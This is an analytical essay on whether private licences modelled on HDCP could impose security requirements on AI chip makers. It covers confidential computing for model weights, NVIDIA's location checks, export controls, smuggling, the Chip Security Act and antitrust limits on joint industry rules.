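A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, remove its safety training and adapt it to other purposes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, which puts them in a similar position to the studios. They own something that chips need for some of their most profitable uses, and they can decide which chips receive it.

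Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how such a system could work:

1. The company stores its weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption keys on a separate computer, the keyserver.
2. A server that is going to run the model starts up, and a security chip records each stage of the process.
3. The server sends the keyserver a signed report showing that it is running reviewed code and has disabled certain debugging features.
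4. The keyserver checks the report and releases the keys only if the server passes.
5. A small trusted program on the server decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator. It returns the model's output in encrypted form and never releases the weights.

A Blu-ray player does much the same when it checks that HDCP is working before sending a film to a television. Anthropic called its design an early sketch and said it was too soon to predict what would come of it, but the technology is already in commercial use. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta all run systems meant to keep users' data private even from the companies hosting the servers.

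AI companies have good reason to insist on confidential computing, because their main asset is their model weights, which could be stolen. Jang quotes a second RAND report, on protecting model weights, which found "overwhelming agreement" among experts that confidential computing should be part of the answer. In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending it to AI accelerators, and Google DeepMind included TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework.

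Customer demand has also influenced chip makers before. Jang heard at an industry workshop in October 2025 that NVIDIA had started research on confidential computing for its graphics chips because one customer asked for it. At the same workshop, a Google representative said TPUs did not support it yet and that more demand might lead the company to plan for it. Google announced the TPU 8tx the following year. The order of events does not prove that customers caused the change, but Google is marketing the chip to governments and regulated companies with sensitive data.

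So far AI companies have asked for confidential computing without making it a condition. In its post, Anthropic urges chip designers to add the feature, but also describes a workaround for accelerators that lack it, in which the trusted program runs on the server's main processor and passes the decrypted weights to the accelerator. Jang reports that Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs admit in their full paper that this approach is not airtight.

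AI companies have a practical reason to accept unprotected chips, because they need many chips and get them from several suppliers. By November 2025 Anthropic was using chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and OpenAI had agreed deals with AMD and Broadcom to add to its NVIDIA chips. While a studio that refused to let its films play on unprotected screens lost some viewers, an AI company that refused to use unprotected chips could lose a large part of its computing capacity.

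The companies could phase in a requirement, as AACS did when it ended analogue outputs. They could accept the workaround on existing chips and announce a date after which new models would run only on accelerators with native protection. A chip maker that missed the date could still sell to companies that train their own models or run open ones, whose weights anyone can download. It would lose business from the AI companies that set the date and from the clouds that serve their models.

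### Factories, memory and processor designs

A licence could be attached to access to chip factories, since a chip maker without a factory can't produce its chips. As of 2023, Ansari notes, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips, and most designers of AI accelerators have no factory of their own. If TSMC refused to manufacture any accelerator without attestation, few large companies could ignore the requirement.

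TSMC would gain very little from such a rule, however. A studio that demands HDCP is protecting its own films, but TSMC loses nothing when someone misuses a chip it made for a customer. It would have to pay to check designs and might lose some orders to Samsung or Intel. A government could give TSMC a reason to adopt the rule by threatening penalties, but the rule would then rest on public law, and TSMC's contracts would only pass it on to customers.

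Other suppliers could also write conditions into their contracts, but each would risk losing business to its rivals. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate chip-design software.

Licensed processor designs are a weaker basis for such a licence. Arm licenses designs and instruction sets that many companies use for the main processors in their servers. A chip maker can build an accelerator without Arm's technology, or pair it with another company's processor.

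Arm has also found it hard to enforce its terms against a big customer. In 2022 it ended the licences of Nuvia, a start-up that Qualcomm had bought, and demanded that Qualcomm destroy the designs Nuvia had developed under them. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm's own licence from Arm covered the resulting chips.

Ansari concludes that without a legal mandate, mechanisms that need hardware changes or coordination between firms are "effectively unavailable". HDCP required both and spread without a general mandate, but the studios backed it. Factories and memory suppliers have as much control over manufacturers as the studios had, but not the same motive, so Ansari's conclusion seems right for them, though it is less certain for model weights.

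### NVIDIA's own terms

NVIDIA controls CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips, and NVLink, the fast connection between them. Its software licences already restrict what people do with hardware. In 2017 it changed the licence for its consumer graphics drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Customers owned the cards, but they needed the drivers to use them. The CUDA licence has also forbidden users from reverse-engineering the software's output to translate it for another company's chips.

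These clauses show that a software licence can limit where a chip operates and what its owner does with it. But they bind NVIDIA's customers, and a rival chip maker that does not use CUDA does not have to accept them.

A licence for NVLink would come closer to binding other chip makers. NVIDIA's NVLink Fusion programme, announced in 2025, lets other companies connect their own processors and accelerators to NVIDIA's systems. NVIDIA could make attestation a condition of joining. A company that refused would lose access to NVLink, but it could still sell complete systems that use a different connection. NVIDIA also has mixed motives, since a common security rule might reassure its customers but would make its partners' chips more attractive.

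No outsider could use such a licence to bind NVIDIA itself. NVIDIA would be writing rules for its competitors, without an outside party such as the studios in HDCP to hold it to the same standard.

NVIDIA has recently used its position to impose location checks on some customers. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the US to use a service called Fleet Intelligence. The service lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It already covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement.

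NVIDIA first presented the software as opt-in, and Converge Digest reported the company's assurances that it contained no hardware tracking, kill switch or backdoor. About a year later, the software became a condition for one group of customers. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as part of a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The company's chief executive was due to face Congress the next day over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China.

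This is the clearest existing case of a private contract that requires a check on AI chips. As with HDCP, a function that had been optional for customers became compulsory once a company with enough market power demanded it. But here the demand came from a chip maker under political pressure, and it applied to that chip maker's own customers. The software also cannot change how a chip behaves, so if a cloud company refused to install it, NVIDIA would have to respond by other means, such as withholding future deliveries.

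### Buyers, lenders and insurers

A large customer can set terms without owning any models or factories. In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests from iPhones and other devices, to Google's data centres. According to Google Cloud (2026), the two companies worked with Intel and NVIDIA to build a platform that met Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. Apple had its own reason to insist on these goals because it had promised its users privacy, and a chip that could not support the design would have lost the contract.

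Apple's terms cover only the machines that handle Apple's requests, and the same data centre can hold thousands of other chips with no such protection. Many buyers would have to adopt similar terms before a chip maker found it cheaper to put the function in every product, which is roughly what happened with HDMI chips for televisions.

Lenders have a more direct interest in location. In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its NVIDIA chips. A bank holding chips as collateral would want to know that they were still in the borrower's data centre and that nobody had sold them abroad. Regular location checks would be cheaper than sending inspectors.

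Offline licensing would give the bank even more power, because the bank could stop the chips from working if the borrower failed to pay. But it could also lower the chips' resale price, which the bank would be relying on to recover its money. A second-hand buyer would pay less for an accelerator that needed someone else's permission to run.

Insurers would benefit similarly, since thieves have less reason to steal a chip that stops working without a new licence. But lenders and insurers care about theft, default and falling prices, so they would have little reason to ask what a borrower was training if the chips stayed in place and earned enough to repay the loan.

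### HDCP's terms applied to model weights

Closed model weights are the best candidate of the four, because the companies that hold them have a commercial reason to insist on secure chips. These companies could set up a joint licensing body, as the founders of AACS did, to turn their separate purchasing decisions into a common licence. Anthropic has considered letting other parties validate the trusted code and run independent keyservers, which would give any one AI company less control.

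Rohlf (2024) compared hardware-enabled mechanisms with digital rights management in general, on the grounds that the two are designed and enforced in very similar ways. No published comparison with HDCP is known, so the table below is a new analysis.

| HDCP term | What it does for displays | Equivalent for AI chips | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued keys | DCP sells the secret keys for each device | The joint body certifies each chip maker's signing keys | NVIDIA already creates and verifies its own keys |
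| Compliance rules | A television may not copy a film or pass it on unprotected | A chip may decrypt weights only in protected memory and run only approved code | The rules protect one secret for months or years, not a two-hour film |
| Robustness rules | Common tools must not be enough to extract keys | Keys and weights must also resist the people who run the data centre | Attackers may include governments with specialised laboratories |
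| Component sales limits | HDCP chips go mainly to other licensees | Accelerators go only to data centres that accept the rules | With fewer buyers, checks could continue after the sale |
| Third-party rights | Studios can ask a court to stop sales | AI companies can do the same | AI companies are also major customers and can stop buying |
| Revocation | New discs and broadcasts carry a list of cancelled devices | The keyserver refuses to release keys | Refusal takes effect at the next request, with no list to distribute |

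The match is closest for compliance rules. According to Jang, RAND's report on model weights already contains a short version of such rules. At the report's second-highest security level, the protected part of the chip should run only audited and signed code, which may output the model's response but not the weights or their encryption key. A licence could make these rules a contractual duty and require a chip maker that broke them to pay damages.

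Revocation would be much stronger than in HDCP, where DCP cannot use it to punish a breach of the rules. A keyserver could reject an entire generation of chips the day someone found a flaw in them. Because a mistaken refusal could shut down billions of dollars' worth of equipment, chip makers would probably demand limits on this power before signing, such as notice periods and arbitration like those in DCP's licence.

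A licence attached to issued keys would be harder to negotiate. DCP could make its own keys essential because HDCP was new and no manufacturer had a rival system. NVIDIA already has its own signing keys and verification service, and a customer that trusts them does not need a joint licensing body. That body would therefore have to persuade AI companies to reject certificates they accept today.

### What a chip can do without permission

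A chip that already holds a usable model can keep computing without anyone's permission, whereas a television needs an authorised source for every protected film.

An AI company keeps some control over its own closed models. In Anthropic's design, the weights stay encrypted in storage, so a restarted server would presumably have to pass the attestation check again before it could load them. But NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. If an AI company stopped trusting a data centre, a server already running could continue until someone turned it off or the company cut its connection.

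The company could also attach rules about use to its own models. Anthropic suggests that the trusted program might one day require a signature from a safety classifier, a system that screens requests for dangerous content, before running the model. A data centre could then host the model but not use it for requests the classifier had rejected, a restriction that goes further than any HDCP imposed.

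None of these controls applies to a model that the chip's owner trained, downloaded or stole in unencrypted form. They also don't limit training, because a company that trains a model from scratch starts with random numbers and doesn't have to request encrypted weights or meet a keyserver's conditions. If the licence is meant to limit very large training runs, closed weights therefore give the licensing body almost no control over them.

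Offline licensing would fill that gap, because the chip would need renewed permission to keep working, whatever it was computing. But it would reverse the incentives that made HDCP spread. HDCP made a television worth more to its buyer, whereas almost any buyer would value an accelerator less if it stopped working when its licence ran out. AI companies would have to insist on offline licensing even though it would limit their own training. They might accept that limit if it also bound all their rivals, but they do not need offline licensing to protect their weights.

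Partial coverage is also a bigger problem for a limit on computing than it was for HDCP. When some televisions lacked HDCP, the studios could still protect the films they sent to the rest. Rohlf argues that offline licensing and similar controls would give no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip had them, because an adversary would use chips without them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that even if every new chip had such controls, chips already in use would run for years with few or none.

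## Which AI chip makers could refuse such a licence?

A chip maker can refuse a licence if it can do without what the licence offers. Access to closed model weights matters a great deal to companies that sell accelerators to American clouds, but hardly at all to Huawei. More makers need access to chip factories, but the companies that run those factories have little reason to demand licence terms. A new licence would not apply to chips that customers already own.

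### NVIDIA and AMD

NVIDIA sells to the AI companies that own closed models and to the clouds that run them, so a joint demand from those companies would affect much of its business. But those companies also depend on NVIDIA. In the quarters that ended in autumn 2025, its data-centre sales were $51.2 billion, about twelve times AMD's $4.3 billion, and AMD's figure included ordinary server processors. An AI company that boycotted NVIDIA might run short of chips while NVIDIA still had enough customers. The studios did not depend on any television maker in this way.

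Whether NVIDIA accepted a licence would probably depend on the terms. A rule requiring attestation would require little change, because its recent chips already support it. NVIDIA would have more reason to resist letting an outside body certify its signing keys, and it has publicly rejected anything that could switch a chip off.

AMD is in a weaker position to refuse. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts' worth of its accelerators over several years, and a customer of that size can ask for design changes. AMD would probably sign the licence but negotiate over the deadline. It would need time to comply because its accelerators have relied on the server's main processor for confidential computing.

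NVIDIA and AMD both use TSMC's factories, so a rule imposed there would reach them equally. A licence for NVIDIA's NVLink connection would not reach AMD, which supports a rival called UALink.

### Google, Amazon and others that design their own chips

Google designs TPUs and owns Gemini, so it can run its best model on its own chips without anyone's permission. Other AI companies have some influence over it as customers. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs, and if it insisted on protected memory, Google would have to supply it or risk the contract. Google might then build protected memory into every TPU because a single design is cheaper, but it would not have to turn it on for Gemini.

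Sony had a similar double role in home video, because it owned a film studio and made televisions. It still helped found AACS and accepted common rules. But Sony's televisions also had to show other studios' films, whereas a TPU running Gemini does not need another company's model.

Amazon is more exposed to pressure. In October 2025 it opened a group of data centres built for Anthropic, with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Amazon has its own models, but if it refused Anthropic's terms, it would risk losing its most important Trainium customer. Amazon also has leverage over Anthropic, as a large investor and one of its main suppliers.

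Meta and Microsoft design accelerators too, and OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom. OpenAI doesn't need a licence to control that chip because it can build its requirements into the design.

These companies mostly keep their chips and rent out the computing, so limits like DCP's on who may buy components would have little effect on them. A licence would have to regulate how they use the chips.

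### Huawei and other Chinese makers

Huawei could refuse most easily. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so they have no business there to withhold from it.

Factories would give a licensor no better leverage over Huawei, because US export controls already bar TSMC from making Huawei's advanced chips. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tighter controls, notes that TSMC came under investigation after its chips were found in a Huawei Ascend 910B processor. The controls have pushed Huawei towards Chinese factories with less advanced equipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. Its output may well have grown since.

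Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The act could reduce the number of chips Huawei makes but could not control what they do. The US embargo also makes a licence harder to impose on Huawei. It has already cut the company off from what a licensor could offer, so Huawei would lose nothing by refusing.

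China's government could order Huawei to build verification into its chips, perhaps as part of an agreement with the United States. Such an agreement would be a treaty binding both governments, and private companies could at most help write the technical standard.

### Start-ups

Whether a start-up could refuse the licence would depend on its customers. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of computing from the chip start-up Cerebras, which could hardly refuse a security rule from a customer that large. Other start-ups, including SambaNova, have built cloud services around open-weight models, so they would have much less reason to sign a licence attached to closed weights.

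Joining would also cost more than joining HDCP did. A small television company could pay DCP $15,000 a year and buy a finished HDMI chip. A start-up with one accelerator on the market might have to redesign it, which can take more than a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Ready-made designs could reduce this work. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have developed an open-source root of trust called Caliptra, which covers part of it but does not encrypt an accelerator's memory.

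| Maker | Closed weights | Advanced factories | US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Strong, but AI companies also need its chips | Depends on TSMC | Apply to its exports |
| AMD | Strong, mainly through OpenAI | Depends on TSMC | Apply to its exports |
| Google | Weak for Gemini, stronger for TPUs that Anthropic uses | Depends on outside factories | Apply to chips it sends abroad |
| Amazon | Fairly strong, through Anthropic | Depends on outside factories | Apply to chips it sends abroad |
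| Huawei | None | Already cut off from TSMC | Limit its supplies but cannot set its designs |
| Start-ups | Depends on the customer | Depend on outside factories | Apply to exports by American firms |

### Chips already sold or smuggled

A licence signed in 2027 would cover chips made afterwards. Some older chips could still join a licensed system, because recent NVIDIA chips already support attestation. AI companies could refuse to send closed weights to the rest. But owners of older chips could still train models and run open-weight ones.

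NVIDIA's new requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence will extend the service to some existing chips, though Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date. The service already covered about 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions NVIDIA has sold.

Smugglers and their customers have no reason to accept such a licence voluntarily. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China. FDD Action cites a Reuters report from February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. In March, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker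 Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

Older chips become less important over time. If the world's total AI computing capacity doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up at most an eighth of it after three years. But they could still do everything they can do now, so their shrinking share helps a policy that aims to keep rivals behind more than one that aims to stop a particular dangerous use.

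### Why open-weight models weaken the licence

Record companies failed to impose copy-protected music partly because customers already had CDs and MP3s. Similarly, an accelerator that cannot receive Claude or GPT can still run capable open-weight models, and its maker can advertise that no AI company controls it.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A company that sorts invoices or answers routine questions may never notice the gap, but a software company that wants the most capable coding agent will, and so will a cloud provider whose customers ask for a particular closed model. Access to closed weights therefore gives makers of top-end chips a strong reason to accept a licence, and other chip makers a weak one.

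A closed model also loses its advantage sooner than a film does. A studio has the exclusive right to its film for decades, and no other film is quite the same. If an open model matches today's best closed model within a year, a chip maker that stayed outside the licence waits at most a year to offer its customers the same performance. AI companies would have to keep producing better models to keep the licence attractive.

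Some AI developers also weaken their own position by releasing open-weight models. OpenAI and Google have both done so, as has NVIDIA, which gains when customers have more reasons to buy chips. A film studio would likewise have had more trouble insisting on HDCP if it had given away good films in an unprotected format.

Smuggling adds to the problem. If DeepSeek trained its model on smuggled chips, as Reuters reported, those chips helped produce, despite the controls, the kind of model that makes it easier to do without closed weights.

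The owners of closed models can still protect their own weights by refusing to use insecure chips, whatever open models exist. But open models take away their ability to use that refusal to set rules for the whole industry.

### NVIDIA, China and the supporters of location checks

In the summer of 2025, after the US government allowed NVIDIA to sell its H20 chip in China again, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door, a hidden means of access. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*, NVIDIA denied that it did, then published a longer statement by its chief security officer, David Reber.

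That statement, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber compares such a switch to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and that let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users distrusted it because officials could get access. Reber also distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that customers use knowingly, such as a phone's remote-wipe function.

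The leak of HDCP's master key had mild consequences, partly because nobody could use the key to switch off existing televisions. A leaked key for offline licensing could remove the limits on all the chips, or perhaps let an attacker withhold permission from them. Designers could reduce the danger by dividing the key among several organisations, but a leak could still do far more harm than HDCP's did.

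The objection is weaker against location checks, which only report where a chip is. NVIDIA now requires some customers to accept them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers there must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. These customers know about the software, as Reber said they should, but they cannot decline it and keep their partner status. Like a television company offered DCP's licence, they are formally free to refuse, but refusing is expensive.

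NVIDIA's position on legislation has shifted as well. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Huang of spending $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill on chip exports and now claiming to support it. Huang did not recall the remark Banks attributed to him.

Supporters also make a commercial argument for location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without them, US officials must choose between broad restrictions, which drive buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which let smuggling grow. With them, it argues, officials could approve more sales to honest customers. The group also says that measuring how long signals take to travel to and from known servers protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance.

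The privacy argument is fairly strong for location alone. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify a country and far too coarse to follow a person. It can still leave doubt near a border, as with Singapore and the data centres of Johor, Malaysia, which are less than 20 miles apart.

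China objects to the legislation as a whole, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its July response to three bills that included the tracking requirement. Chinese officials had already treated a rumour about the H20 as a security matter, so a US law requiring trackers would give them a better reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. NVIDIA might lose little business in China, since it has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips last quarter. It has more to lose in countries where both American and Chinese suppliers can compete.

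### Where the Chip Security Act stands

A US law could bind makers that would refuse a private licence. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop AI chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

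The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move between foreign owners. The mechanism must use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect and, as far as practicable, make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

This does not necessarily mean a new function in the chip. U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version from July 2025, lists several acceptable mechanisms:

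- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips
- location checks using signals to a trusted server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department approves

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department decides which methods to use, so it could choose inspections and require no location signal. Rehman, who has no legal training, also argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice and that the deadlines are too slow for the pace of AI. Both are reasonable criticisms of the text. One advantage of the slow deadlines is that chip makers could build the function into their next generation of chips.

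The bill would also require chip makers to report suspected diversion and the Commerce Department to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The bill would not regulate what a customer may train or run. Because it applies only to exports, a data centre in Texas could use chips without the mechanism.

Its best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. In July 2026 the Senate's managers planned to add it to their version, together with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months. The plan gained support in November after a national-security scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three. Faisal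 describes him as the last lawmaker whose agreement the plan needed.

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The estimate came before news of Scott's approval had spread.

House Republicans had published the text of the defence bill by December 9. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran. It would also cap total shipments of a wider class of chips to China at half of those to customers in the United States. The article does not mention location tracking. Neither the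 bill nor the Chip Security Act had become law.

Export licences can influence manufacturers in the meantime. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries it considers likely points of diversion. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried about the delay for honest customers but said that if promising to install NVIDIA's tool helped them get approval, "we're going to do it".

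HDCP spread in a similar way. The rules described there do not name Fleet Intelligence, but a company may adopt it to get something it needs. Unlike with HDCP, a government controls the permission, so the arrangement applies only where US export law does and can change with the administration.

### Could AI companies jointly exclude a chip maker?

An AI company that decides on its own to run its models only on secure chips faces little legal risk in the United States, where businesses are generally free to choose their suppliers. The risk grows when rivals agree to do this, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An excluded chip maker could sue for three times its losses.

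The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in 1961, in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*. A trade association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant, which made a burner, alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors took part in them, and that gas utilities refused to supply gas for its unapproved product. The court allowed the case to proceed. An AI chip maker could make nearly the same complaint if model developers refused to supply weights for its unapproved accelerator.

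Later decisions were more favourable to joint rules. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the court reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups that have market power or control something competitors need. Courts judge other joint exclusions under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A small group of AI companies with the best closed models might well have that kind of power, so they could not count on being judged under the rule of reason.

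A safety purpose would not by itself protect a licence from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. A licence that required encrypted memory would be easier to defend, because it sets a quality standard and lets chip makers compete to meet it. A licence that capped how much computing each signatory could use for training would look much more like an agreement to limit output.

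AI companies already face a lawsuit over looser cooperation than a joint licence. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a case filed in September 2026 by chatbot subscribers, who allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The subscribers have to persuade a court that these statements amount to an agreement, whereas an excluded chip maker could point to the signed licence.

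Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill, according to a report that month (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The exemption has powerful opponents. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time, and Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

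The lack of an exemption may matter less than the companies suggest. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked competition experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants regulators to define "safe harbours", meaning types of cooperation they promise not to challenge.

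A company's lawyers may still advise against a joint licence, even if it would probably survive in court. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the mere prospect of an investigation may deter cooperation that would benefit the public.

HDCP offers some useful safeguards, though an AI licence would need stronger ones.

| Safeguard | HDCP | Licence for AI chips |
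|---|---|---|
| Independent licensor | DCP belongs to Intel, which also makes chips | A body that no AI company or chip maker controls |
| Open, uniform terms | Manufacturers can sign the same published licence | The same published terms and fees for every chip maker |
| Objective tests | Tests exist but are optional | Outside laboratories, written reasons and a right of appeal |
| Separate decisions | Studios write HDCP into their own contracts | Each AI company decides whether to require the licence |
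| Narrow purpose | Protection of video | Protection of weights, with no limits on prices or output |

An independent licensor would matter most for Google, because Google would otherwise help to judge NVIDIA's chips while selling its own. If the licence were open to every qualified maker, the licensor would have to accept Huawei if its chips passed the tests, unless a government prohibited it. The licensor should leave the decision to exclude Huawei to the government, because a private agreement to exclude competitors by nationality would be hard to justify as a technical standard.

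The companies could also ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department issued favourable letters for two DVD patent pools in 1998 and 1999. Neither such a letter nor open terms nor independence would prevent an excluded company from suing. LegendSky accused DCP of protecting a monopoly, and DCP had to deal with the claim until they settled.

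### How many chips could escape before the rule failed?

HDCP remained useful to the studios after its master key leaked because they wanted to influence what ordinary customers could buy, and a few unlicensed boxes did not change what most shops sold. A rule for AI chips might have a much smaller margin for failure, depending on its purpose.

If a licence covered 99% of ten million accelerators, it would miss 100,000. xAI's Colossus cluster, one of the largest in the world, had that many H100s when it opened in 2024. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, roughly 35 times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

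A licence meant to prevent any unapproved training run on that scale would therefore fail if one owner controlled the uncovered 1%. It would work much better if those chips were spread among a thousand owners who could not easily combine them. The percentage of chips covered is of little use without knowing the size of the largest group of uncovered chips that could be used together.

Protecting weights has a similar weakness, because a thief needs to succeed only once and no later revocation can retrieve the copy. But an AI company can choose where it sends its weights, so a chip outside the licence poses no direct threat to them. The danger is a flaw in a chip the company trusts. A licence with few members and strict testing may therefore protect weights better than one that nearly every chip maker joins.

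For some other purposes, controls can be worth imposing even when some sufficiently powerful chips get through, so Rohlf's claim that such controls give no protection is too strong. Export controls, for example, are meant partly to slow a rival down. A developer limited to a tenth of the chips needs about ten times as long for the same training run, all else being equal. Buyers outside the system may also pay higher prices and lose access to repairs, warranties and software support.

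Partial coverage can also help investigators. If most data centres verify their chips routinely, officials can concentrate on the rest. A large unexplained order from a company that refuses verification would stand out more than it does today.

That evidence would be useful mainly for deciding where to investigate, because a company might refuse a licence simply because it makes chips for open models, cannot afford a redesign or distrusts the licensor. The largest group of unlicensed companies would probably be in China. US officials already know about Huawei and its customers there, and US inspectors have no right to enter their data centres.
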